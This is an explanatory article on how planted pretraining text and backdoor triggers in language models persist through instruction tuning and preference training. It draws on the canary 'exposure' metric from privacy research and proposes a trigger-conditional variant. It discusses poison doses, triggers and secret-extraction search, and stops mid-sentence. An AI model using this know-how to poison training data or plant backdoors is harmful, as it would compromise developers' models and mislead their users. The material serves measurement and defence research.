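# Measuring how rare poisoned pretraining text survives instruction tuning and preference training

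## How planted text reaches a finished model

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer does not want. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, that material is text. The obvious place to plant it is the public web, where developers collect most of their training data. Web text goes mainly into the first stage of training, and several more stages follow before anyone uses the model, so measuring the effect of planted text requires following it through every stage.

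### From raw text to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is often a single token, a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplied together, these give the probability of a whole document:

Pr(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) · Pr(x₂ | x₁) · … · Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to make the documents in a very large corpus more probable under the model. The training program processes the corpus in batches, and after each batch it adjusts the parameters slightly to make that batch more probable. The procedure is the same regardless of whether a document is true or who wrote it.

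Many companies keep their training methods private, so an open project gives a better view of the whole pipeline. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their pretraining corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most of the rest come from scientific papers, code and mathematics. Two shorter stages follow, which the team still counts as training the base model. The first, "midtraining", uses 100 billion selected tokens, and the second uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

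Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The developers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples at this stage, many of them mathematics and programming problems with solutions written by other models.

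The next stage is preference training, which uses judgements of which answer is better. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Value Drifts* (2025) describes a common version in two steps. The developer first trains a separate reward model on human preferences to score answers, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The judgements don't have to come from people. For the 200,000 pairs used to train their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model.

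Many developers now add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and rates each answer against the rest of its group. If two of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group average is 0.25. In the Olmo 3 version, training makes each right answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the group provides no training signal and the program discards it.

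*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-training methods by where the training answers come from. Instruction tuning and the common form of DPO use answers from an outside source. RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks use answers that the model produces during training. Under these last two methods, a behaviour learned from planted text is neither rewarded nor penalised if it never appears in those answers.

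### Poison, trigger and backdoor

Suppose someone publishes a few hundred web pages in which a pancake recipe always follows a certain made-up word. A developer's crawler collects the pages, and the pretrained model learns to continue the word with a pancake recipe. The pages are technically poison, even though they are harmless. The link between the word and the recipe is the planted association. The word is a trigger, and the association is a backdoor because the model behaves normally when the word is absent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that standard evaluations can easily miss a backdoor because the behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

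A planted association can also work without a trigger. If the pages claimed that a certain village has a blue bridge, anyone who asked about the village might hear about the bridge. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied three backdoors and one planted preference that had no trigger, so it could affect every user who asked about the topic. To measure a backdoor's effect, a researcher can compare the same model's answers with and without the trigger. When there is no trigger, the researcher has to compare the poisoned model with one that never had the poison.

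Some developers have planted harmless triggers in their own training data. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a suite of English-French models that learned to switch languages when a trigger appears, from examples spread through the pretraining corpus. The developers tested the triggers on 1,000 documents from outside the training data, and offer the models as a test bed for poisoning research.

### Who can write into the training data

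Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining is a concern because anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill their own website with text. Companies' post-training data, by contrast, often goes through manual checks and heavy curation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws the same contrast in its diagram of a typical pipeline, where raw internet data is large in quantity and low in quality, and data for later stages is small in quantity and high in quality.

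Size accounts for much of the difference. A person reading one document a minute, day and night, would need more than 7,000 years to read the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus. At the same pace, the 2.27 million instruction examples would take a little over four years, and the 200,000 preference pairs less than five months. A team could plausibly read the post-training data, but the pretraining data is far too large for that, so developers rely on automatic filters. These discard a great deal, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that some text posted in public comment sections would get through.

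Open and closed data partly overlap. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains instruction examples alongside ordinary web pages, as well as questions and answers that a model generated from Reddit posts. The instruction-tuning set draws more than 80,000 of its prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, although another model wrote new answers. Souly and colleagues add that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less. Pretraining still seems the easier route, because an attacker there needs no inside access or knowledge of the developer's methods.

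### Three ways to state a dose

The dose is the amount of planted text, expressed as a number of documents, a number of tokens or a share of the corpus. The poison rate is the planted text's share of all training tokens. Converting between these measures requires only the average length of a planted document and the size of the corpus.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents per model, averaging about 1,680 tokens each, to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes.

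250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens.

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, needed only about 12 billion tokens under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of that corpus, a share more than twenty times as large. The table repeats the calculation for other corpora, all at 1,680 tokens per document.

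| Planted documents | Planted tokens | Corpus size in tokens | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 420,000 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 250 | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| 250 | 420,000 | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% |
| about 59,500 | 100 million | 100 billion | 0.1% |
| about 3.5 million | 5.93 billion | 5.93 trillion | 0.1% |

Experiments commonly poison 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, as Zhang and colleagues did for most of their work. That rate sounds small, but at the scale of Olmo 3 it would mean millions of pages. The same result can therefore look alarming or reassuring depending on whether it is given as a percentage or a number of pages, and either figure is hard to interpret without the corpus size.

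Comparisons can also mislead if they treat a share of documents as a share of tokens. In their simulation of planted comments, Graf and colleagues used texts averaging 37.5 words. A page with one such comment counts as a poisoned document, even though the rest of its text is clean.

The dose that affects what a model learns is the number of times it trains on the planted pages, which can differ from the number of pages someone puts online. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which made up 67% of their filtered web pool, and later repeated some of the highest-quality documents up to seven times. A pipeline like theirs can reduce many identical pages to one copy or turn one page into seven.

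### What is left at the end

The planted text is a tiny part of the pretraining data, and every later training stage uses clean data. How much of the planted text's effect remains in the finished model?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether planted text survives later training by poisoning only the pretraining data, then applying clean instruction tuning and DPO. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the test to agents that work at a computer's command line. They also poisoned only the pretraining data, and trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then put each model through clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and measured the planted behaviour after every stage.

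Rare planted documents contribute directly to very few of a model's training updates. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on roughly 1.5 million batches of about 4 million tokens each. If each of 250 planted documents appeared once, they would appear in at most 250 of those batches, and a document of 1,680 tokens would make up about 0.04% of its batch. All the other batches change the parameters for unrelated reasons, and post-training then changes them again, which could erase any effect of the planted text.

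Planted text could still survive post-training, which is short compared with pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, post-training took about 9 of 56 days, including repeated trial runs. If the clean post-training data never contains the trigger, no example in it directly contradicts the planted association. And when a developer penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, that starting point already includes whatever pretraining left behind.

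Neither argument gives a number, so experiments are needed to measure persistence. Here, persistence means a measurable difference, after a given stage of post-training, between a poisoned model and an otherwise identical clean one. The comparison is needed because planted behaviours can also occur by chance. For example, any assistant will sometimes offer a pancake recipe, so only a higher rate than in the clean model counts as evidence that the poison worked.

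### The same problem in privacy research

Privacy researchers studied this problem earlier because their version of it needs no attacker. People's messages contain card numbers, addresses and other secrets, so a company that trains a text-completion model on those messages also trains it on the secrets. Each secret may occur only once or a few times in the data set. The company needs to know whether the model will reproduce it for a stranger.

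Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, showed that even a very small model could memorize a planted sentence. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 parameters, too small to store the whole data set. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number. They had stopped training when the model did best on unseen text, so the usual explanation, training too long on too little data, did not apply. They also used their method to limit the exposure of private data in Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting text to people writing email.

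A language model can memorize some of its training text even when the data set is very large. Many people had assumed otherwise, because a large model that passes over its data only a few times performs almost equally well on training text and new text, which suggested that it had memorized little. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They selected 1,800 passages from its output that looked memorized, and more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training data. Some of the recovered strings, including names and phone numbers, occurred in only one training document.

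As in a statement of dose, "one document" here does not mean that the model was trained on the text only once. GPT-2's training passed over its corpus about 12 times, and a string could occur several times on a single page. Even so, the result undermined the reassurance people had taken from average error. The model's error was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text, and that small gap did not show which passages it could reproduce. An average over billions of documents would be just as uninformative about 250 planted ones.

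A leaked secret and a planted behaviour are different harms, but both start from a few documents in a very large corpus, and in both cases the developer needs to find out whether the model retained them. *The Secret Sharer* inserted harmless random sequences, called canaries, into the training data a known number of times instead of waiting for real secrets to surface. It then measured how strongly the model favoured the canaries over similar sequences left out of the data. Zhang and colleagues later proposed that developers do the same with harmless backdoors, planting them at several poison rates in large pretraining runs and testing for them after all training ends.

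## Canaries and the exposure metric

*The Secret Sharer* measures memorization by planting harmless sequences, called canaries, in a model's training data. This takes much less compute than measuring memorization directly. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define memorization as the influence that a training example has on the model's prediction of that same example. Measuring this directly means training some models with the example and others without it, then comparing how well the two groups predict it. On a large data set, even an efficient version of this procedure takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is infeasible for a large language model.

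The canary method needs only one training run. Carlini and colleagues drew each secret at random from a large set of similar strings, so a model that never trained on the canary would, on average, rank it in the middle of the set. A much higher rank suggests that the model learned the canary from the inserted copies.

### Planting a secret and ranking it

The steps below use an example from their experiments with a small network and 5 megabytes of financial news.

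1. Choose a format with an empty slot, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. The set of all possible fillings is the randomness space, R. Here it contains |R| = 10⁹ strings.
2. Draw one filling, with every filling equally likely. Carlini and colleagues drew 281265017.
3. Insert the completed sentence a chosen number of times. With several canaries, some can go in once and others tens or thousands of times.
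4. Train the model with the same program and settings as the final product.
5. Compute the model's probability for the inserted sentence and for every other filling, and sort them.

The sorting uses log-perplexity, which is the probability of a text converted to bits:

Px(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If a text has three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 64. Lower values mean more probable text. Log-perplexity alone is weak evidence about memorization, because a line from a nursery rhyme will have a low value in any decent model of English, and a string of unrelated words will have a high one even if it was in the training data. A text's log-perplexity therefore has to be compared with that of other fillings of the same format.

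The canary's rank is the number of fillings, including the canary itself, whose log-perplexity is no higher than the canary's. The most probable filling has rank 1. Exposure follows from the rank:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

In the nine-digit experiment, the canary was the most probable string, at 14.63 bits. The second most probable string differed from it by one digit and, at 18.56 bits, was about 15 times less probable. The next strings were also slight variations on the canary. Exposure can be computed for any model that assigns probabilities to sequences, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

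### What the number means

With a billion candidates, log₂ |R| is about 29.9, so no canary in this format can have a higher exposure than that.

| Rank among 10⁹ candidates | Share of candidates at least as probable | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a thousand | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 (the median) | half | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | all | 0 |

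Each extra bit of exposure halves the share of candidates that are at least as probable as the canary. Exposure also measures how much the model reduces the number of guesses needed to find the canary. Guessing a nine-digit number in random order takes about 500 million attempts on average, while guessing from most to least probable under the model takes as many attempts as the canary's rank. At rank 1,000, the model reduces the number of attempts by a factor of 500,000, or 18.9 bits. The table gives 19.9 because Carlini and colleagues dropped a constant of 1 from the formula for simplicity.

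Exposure values from different canary formats are not directly comparable. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3. A canary with that exposure is the most probable of all 10,000 codes, but in the nine-digit format the same exposure would put it at rank 100,000.

### Estimating exposure from a sample

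Ranking a billion strings is feasible for a small network, but many formats allow far more. Carlini and colleagues estimated that checking every 16-digit card number would take 4,100 years on one ordinary graphics processor. Another of their formats, eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, has about 2¹⁴⁴ possible strings.

They solved this by rewriting exposure as −log₂(rank / |R|), which depends only on the share of candidates that are at least as probable as the canary. A random sample is enough to estimate that share. If 40 of 10,000 random candidates are at least as probable as the canary, the estimated share is 0.004 and the exposure is about 8.

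Sampling works badly for the canaries that matter most. If none of the 10,000 sampled candidates is as probable as the canary, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of all candidates are, which puts the exposure above 11.7, but it could be 12 or 40. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran into this limit in their tests of models that read screenshots. They drew each secret from a set of 2⁴³ codes and compared it with 19,999 sampled alternatives, so the highest exposure they could measure was 14.3. As they point out, a canary at that level ranks first only within the sample. Hundreds of millions of the remaining codes could still be more probable.

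In the other method, extrapolation, the tester fits a smooth curve to the log-perplexities of the sampled candidates and calculates how much of the area under the curve lies below the canary's value. Carlini and colleagues used a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. A statistical test on a million candidates found no significant mismatch between the curve and the data. This supports the fit for the bulk of the distribution, but the estimate for a strongly memorized canary depends on the extreme tail, where a sample has few values or none. Estimates from the curve can also exceed log₂ |R|, the maximum for true exposure. This sometimes helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead of the rest.

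### How many copies it took

Carlini and colleagues tested recurrent networks, the standard design for language before today's models. The number of copies they needed varied enormously.

| Model | Training data | Copies of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small character-level network | 5 MB of financial news | 1 | over 30, first of 10⁹ |
| English–Vietnamese translator | 100,000 sentence pairs | 1 | about 10 |
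| English–Vietnamese translator | 100,000 sentence pairs | 4 | fully memorized |
| Smart Compose | billions of word sequences | 10,000 | 10 |

Ten thousand copies of a canary in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, had roughly the effect of a single copy in the translation model's data. At the lowest frequencies, about one in a billion, exposure in Smart Compose was negligible. Carlini and colleagues attribute the low values to the size of the data set, because training on so much text repeated each canary less often than training the small models, which involved many passes over their data. In a test on a tenth of the financial news data, the exposure of a single inserted canary was 3 after one pass and 8 after three.

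Training settings also affected exposure. Carlini and colleagues trained networks of the same size for the same number of passes over the data, but varied the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each update. The networks reached similar test error, but the canary's average exposure was 9.0 with batches of 16 and 32.5 with batches of 128. A test run with different settings could therefore give a misleading picture of the final model, which is why the fourth step of the method requires matching them.

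Models memorized real secrets much as they did artificial ones. The Enron emails, which US regulators released during their investigation of the company, contain credit card and social security numbers that employees had typed. Carlini and colleagues trained one model per employee and measured the exposure of ten such numbers. The exposures ranged from 10 to 52, all far above a typical chance value, and the team recovered three of the numbers from the models.

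Repetition has a similar effect in current models, at least during fine-tuning. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to rewrite emails, and added four-digit codes to some of the answers. Codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of about 4. By 16 appearances, the median had reached the maximum and the model often produced the code outright. These figures apply to codes that were not in the prompt, and they depend on when the copies appear in training and which other canaries are in the data.

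### How much exposure luck produces

A canary that never went into the data still has a rank, and sometimes a good one. Its secret is a random draw, so every rank from 1 to |R| is equally likely. Exposure is at least b bits when the rank is at most |R| / 2ᵇ, and therefore:

Pr(exposure ≥ b) ≈ 2⁻ᵇ

Half of all uninserted canaries have an exposure of at least 1, a quarter have at least 2, and one in 1,024 has at least 10. The median is 1. The mean is higher, because a few lucky canaries pull it up:

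mean = ∫₀^∞ 2⁻ᵇ db = 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

Jagielski (2023) derives these baselines in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* and recommends comparing every set of results with them. Jagielski also considers the median usually the better summary, because outliers are common in canary experiments.

The highest exposure in a group of canaries is easy to misread because it tends to rise with the size of the group. Among m uninserted canaries, the expected number with an exposure of at least b is m · 2⁻ᵇ, which equals 1 when b = log₂ m. The best of 1,000 canaries will therefore have an exposure of about 10 by chance alone. An exposure of 10 would be strong evidence of memorization for one canary chosen in advance, but it is no evidence for the best of 1,000. To keep the risk of a false alarm in the whole group at 5%, the threshold must be log₂(1,000 / 0.05) ≈ 14.3. Four-digit codes can't reach that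 value, so a test with 1,000 of them can't single out one memorized canary at this level of confidence.

Averaging over the group is much more sensitive. If the ranks are independent, the median of 1,000 uninserted canaries will nearly always fall between 0.9 and 1.1, so even a median of 1.3 would be a clear sign of memorization. This sensitivity is useful for rare text because the effect on any one canary may be too small to detect.

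Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used email addresses and phone numbers as canaries in four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. When they trained with a method that masks the influence of single examples, mean exposure was between 1.47 and 1.65, close to the 1.44 expected in theory from chance alone. The small excess hardly changed when they retrained with different random seeds. One possible explanation is that the inserted addresses happened to be slightly easier to predict than the ones held back for comparison.

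### Calibrating with a reference model

Some strings are more probable than others even when the training data contains no canary. A model of ordinary text will probably assign 123456789 a higher probability than most nine-digit numbers. Suppose that string has a log-perplexity of 17 bits and the canary has 22, so the canary ranks below it. In a reference model that never trained on the canary, the string has 18 bits and the canary has 30. Relative to that reference, training lowered the canary's log-perplexity by 8 bits and the other string's by only 1, but ranking by raw log-perplexity doesn't show this difference.

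Calibration ranks the candidates by their improvement instead. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, a Google study of fine-tuning, give each canary c the score

s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | pretrained model)

They insert 3,000 canaries and hold back another 3,000 from the same source as a control. Jagielski also advises calibrating where possible, because calibration can considerably raise the measured exposure of memorized canaries.

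If the secret is drawn uniformly at random, the chance baseline holds without calibration, because the model's bias toward certain strings is as likely to raise the canary's exposure as to lower it. Calibration is still useful for detecting weaker memorization. When canaries come from natural text, like the email addresses in the study by Noor and colleagues, calibration can also correct for accidental differences between the inserted and held-back groups.

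An auditor of fine-tuning can use the model from before fine-tuning as a reference. Pretraining starts from random parameters, so an auditor of pretraining usually has to find or train a separate model without the canaries. Testing whether canaries persist through instruction tuning and preference training requires the same kind of reference model.

### Converting exposure to a privacy bound

Jagielski's remaining suggestion is to convert exposure to a lower bound on epsilon (ε), the main parameter of differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the result. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one example, and let A be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

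Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing an example can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. The parameter δ allows a small extra probability, and developers set it close to zero. Developers usually get such a guarantee by capping each example's effect on an update and then adding random noise.

The guarantee also limits membership inference, or guessing whether a known text was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training texts that the guesser correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other texts that the guesser wrongly identifies as training texts. When δ = 0, differential privacy implies TPR / FPR ≤ e^ε. A guesser who exceeds this bound proves that the true ε is larger than the one assumed.

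Exposure supplies the two rates. Let the guesser answer "in the training data" for every text that is more probable than the median canary. Half of the canaries pass, so the TPR is 0.5. By the definition of exposure, the share of uninserted texts that pass is 2 to the power of minus the median exposure. It follows that

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR) = ln 2 · (median exposure − 1)

A median of 1, the chance value, gives a bound of 0. A median of 4 gives about 2.1.

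These rates come from samples, so a valid bound needs a margin for error. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) replaces the TPR with the lower end of its confidence interval and the FPR with the upper end, and also subtracts δ:

ε ≥ ln((TPR_low − δ) / FPR_high)

Suppose 100 of 200 canaries pass the threshold, along with 62 of 1,000 held-back texts. The plain formula gives 2.1. With 95% intervals, the TPR could be as low as 0.43 and the FPR as high as 0.079. Using those values with δ = 0 lowers the bound to about 1.7. The tester should also fix the threshold on separate data, as *Canaries in the Bank* does, so that the choice of threshold doesn't inflate the result by chance.

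If each canary appears k times, Jagielski divides the bound by k, because ε describes the influence of a single example. For the same reason, differential privacy protects less against poison spread across many documents. A guarantee of ε for one document becomes a much weaker 250ε for a group of 250.

A lower bound can also be far below the guaranteed limit. Carlini and colleagues trained their small network with so little noise that the formal guarantee was ε = 10⁹, which is meaningless in practice. Even so, they found no clear leak. The canary's estimated exposure fell from 31.0 to 2.8, a value that chance alone would reach about one time in seven. A little noise may protect well, or a stronger test might have found more leakage.

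### High exposure without the secret in the output

Membership inference, exposure and verbatim extraction all start from the same trained model, but they require different knowledge and support different conclusions.

| Test | What the tester starts with | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The complete text | The text was probably in the training data |
| Exposure | The secret and its format | The model's ranking narrows the search for the secret |
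| Verbatim extraction | The words before the secret | The model outputs the secret |

Membership inference is especially easy to get wrong when the texts are not random canaries. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested several methods on a public benchmark and found that a baseline that did not use the model did as well or better. Canaries are chosen for the training data at random, so a baseline that ignores the model can do no better than chance.

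*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common test for verbatim extraction. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the exact continuation. Most studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

The nine-digit canary would fail this test even though it ranked first among a billion candidates. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, but the canary began with 2. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, so it would never produce the canary from those words.

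For example, suppose a model has to complete a two-digit code. It gives a first digit of 0 a probability of 0.5, with all ten second digits equally likely after it, so each code from 00 to 09 has a probability of 0.05. It gives a first digit of 2 a probability of 0.3, but then follows it with 8 nine times out of ten, so the code 28 has a probability of 0.27, the highest of all hundred codes. Greedy decoding misses 28 because it picks 0 as the first digit.

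Random sampling would find this code quickly, because it picks each token in proportion to its probability. Hayes and colleagues give a real example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage but got the 37th wrong, because the correct token was only the second most probable. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of completing the whole 50-token passage. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so 14 attempts would give a more than 90% chance of producing the passage at least once.

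Sampling can also miss some secrets entirely. Many systems sample only from the k most probable tokens at each step, so if even one token of the secret falls outside that group, the secret can never appear, however many samples are drawn. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, found that with k = 40 the share of texts they could extract levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts per text.

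A canary can have high exposure without appearing in a model's output because exposure compares it only with other fillings of the same format, all of which may be very improbable next to ordinary text. In Smart Compose, the canary with 10,000 copies was about 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase, but it was still unlikely to be suggested to anyone writing an email.

Exposure is a better guide to what a determined searcher could recover. Carlini and colleagues wrote a program that builds possible secrets one token at a time, always taking the most probable string found so far. Adding a token can never make a string more probable, so in the basic version of the search, the first complete string the program takes is the most probable one overall. For a fully memorized nine-digit canary, the search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. It always succeeded when the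 estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. These estimates can slightly exceed the true maximum of 29.9 because they came from the fitted curve. The searcher needs to know the secret's format and see the model's probabilities, and an ordinary chatbot user often can't do either.

Search also recovers more training text from recent models than greedy decoding does. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports verbatim extraction rates for OLMo 2 32B, an open model, of 0.61% with greedy decoding and 1.42% with a method that follows several promising continuations at once. Failure to extract text with greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence that a model has retained nothing.

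Noor and colleagues measured exposure, membership inference and greedy extraction on the same canaries. They checked how well exposure predicted which of the inserted addresses and phone numbers the models would output. In random pairs of one extracted and one unextracted canary, the extracted canary had the higher exposure about 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The measures diverged widely for one model, VaultGemma-1B. After ordinary fine-tuning, a membership test separated inserted from held-back canaries almost perfectly, and mean exposure was 9.0 out of a possible 10. The model output the secret 96% of the time when the data contained ten copies of a canary, but only 4.4% of the time when it contained one.

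## From a memorized secret to a planted behaviour

Carlini and colleagues designed exposure for randomly drawn secrets. Someone who poisons a model may instead want a behaviour, such as a switch to another language, a false claim or an action on the user's computer. The argument for using exposure on poison anyway runs as follows:

1. Poison teaches a model an association.
2. The association changes the probabilities that the model assigns to text.
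3. Exposure depends on those probabilities.
4. Exposure can therefore track poison.

The premises are broadly true, but the conclusion follows only when the planted continuation is a fixed string with many equally plausible alternatives, so other kinds of poison need other measures.

### Testing the premises

Poisoned text teaches associations that can extend to strings it didn't contain. Hu and colleagues used a family of ordinary-looking strings as one of their triggers. After instruction tuning, their 4-billion-parameter model showed the planted behaviour on about 92% of prompts containing a string from this family, whether or not that string had appeared in the poison. A tester who tried only the strings in the poison would underestimate how often the backdoor could fire.

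An association can also be narrower than expected, and stronger in one direction than the other. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on the same web text, but added book passages, biographies, dialogues and test questions to the data of one model in each pair. Given a username from an inserted dialogue, the models did little better than chance at picking that user's persona from ten options. Given the persona, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time when the dialogue had been inserted 64 times.

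A model's output comes from its probabilities, so any change in its behaviour involves a change in them, but it can be hard to find the prompts that reveal the change. After 16 copies of a biography were inserted, an 8-billion-parameter model in the same study supplied a missing fact almost every time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name. Inserting more copies of one set of multiple-choice test questions made the model less accurate when the same questions appeared as sentences with a blank. A negative result on one type of prompt is therefore weak evidence about other types.

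Exposure uses the model's probabilities only to rank one string within one set, so it does not detect poison that leaves that rank unchanged, however much the rest of the output changes. The chance baseline is also valid only if the tester drew the string at random. An attacker chooses a string for its effect, and that string may rank high even without poisoning because it is ordinary text.

### Trigger-conditional exposure

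A backdoor links a trigger to a continuation, so a suitable version of exposure should measure how much the trigger raises the continuation's rank. Carlini and colleagues did something similar for their translation model, scoring the Vietnamese half of a canary given the English half. Trigger-conditional exposure, which is proposed here and is not an established metric, applies the idea to backdoors.

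Let c be an ordinary prompt, t the trigger and y the planted continuation. Let R be a set of continuations, including y, that would be equally plausible to a model without the poison. Rank them by probability twice, once with the trigger in the prompt and once without it:

exposure with trigger = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(y | c, t)

exposure without trigger = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(y | c)

Trigger-conditional exposure is the first value minus the second. The size of the set cancels out:

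trigger-conditional exposure = log₂ [rank(y | c) / rank(y | c, t)]

Each bit represents one halving of the rank when the trigger is added. Without the subtraction, a string that the model favours in every context would look like a backdoor.

A model that never trained on the poison provides the chance baseline. If the tester draws y at random from R before planting it, the two exposures in that model have the same distribution, so their average difference is 0. If they were also independent, the difference would reach d bits with probability ½ · 2⁻ᵈ, or about 1 in 2,000 for 10 bits. In practice, a model tends to assign high probability to the same strings with and without the trigger, which should make large differences even rarer.

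A tester should report both exposures as well as their difference, because a string that ranks first in both cases has a difference of 0 even though the model has clearly memorized it. An unfamiliar word can also change the ranking even without poisoning, so the tester should repeat the measurement with a similar word that was never a trigger. The candidates should have the same number of tokens, because longer strings tend to be less probable.

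### An example through three stages

Suppose a tester links a made-up trigger word to a harmless three-word phrase, drawing each word of the phrase from a list of 128. There are 128³ = 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible phrases. In this invented example, the planted phrase stays at the median rank throughout when the trigger is absent, which gives an exposure of 1.

| Stage | Rank with trigger | Exposure with trigger | Trigger-conditional exposure | Probability of the phrase | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples |
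|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 21 | 20 | 1 in 5 | almost 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 1,024 | 11 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| DPO | 2,048 | 10 | 9 | 1 in 20 million | 0.005% |

A trace of the association survives instruction tuning, although a tester who looked only at output would conclude that it had been erased. Even after DPO, the phrase ranks as more probable than 99.9% of the alternatives. The trace is still much weaker than after pretraining. Because bits are logarithmic, the drop from 20 bits to 10 makes the rank 1,024 times worse. The last drop, from 10 bits to 9, could easily be noise in a single canary.

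Part of the drop after instruction tuning could also come from a change of format, because an assistant receives its prompts in a chat layout that the planted pages may never have used. The tester can separate this effect from forgetting by ranking the phrase in both plain text and chat layout at every stage.

In real models, too, effects appear in the probabilities before they appear in the output. For inserted Wikipedia passages, Wei and colleagues found a significant difference in an 8-billion-parameter model's average log-perplexity per token at 4 copies, but a test of word-for-word output showed a difference only from 16 copies.

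### Behaviours without a string to rank

Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, as did Souly and colleagues. Each poisoned document contained different random text, so there is no fixed continuation to rank. A model could learn the behaviour perfectly and still give each of those strings a negligible probability. Learning the association spreads the model's probability over a huge number of normally unlikely tokens, which the rank of a single string doesn't capture.

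Both teams used perplexity instead, which is log-perplexity per token converted back from bits:

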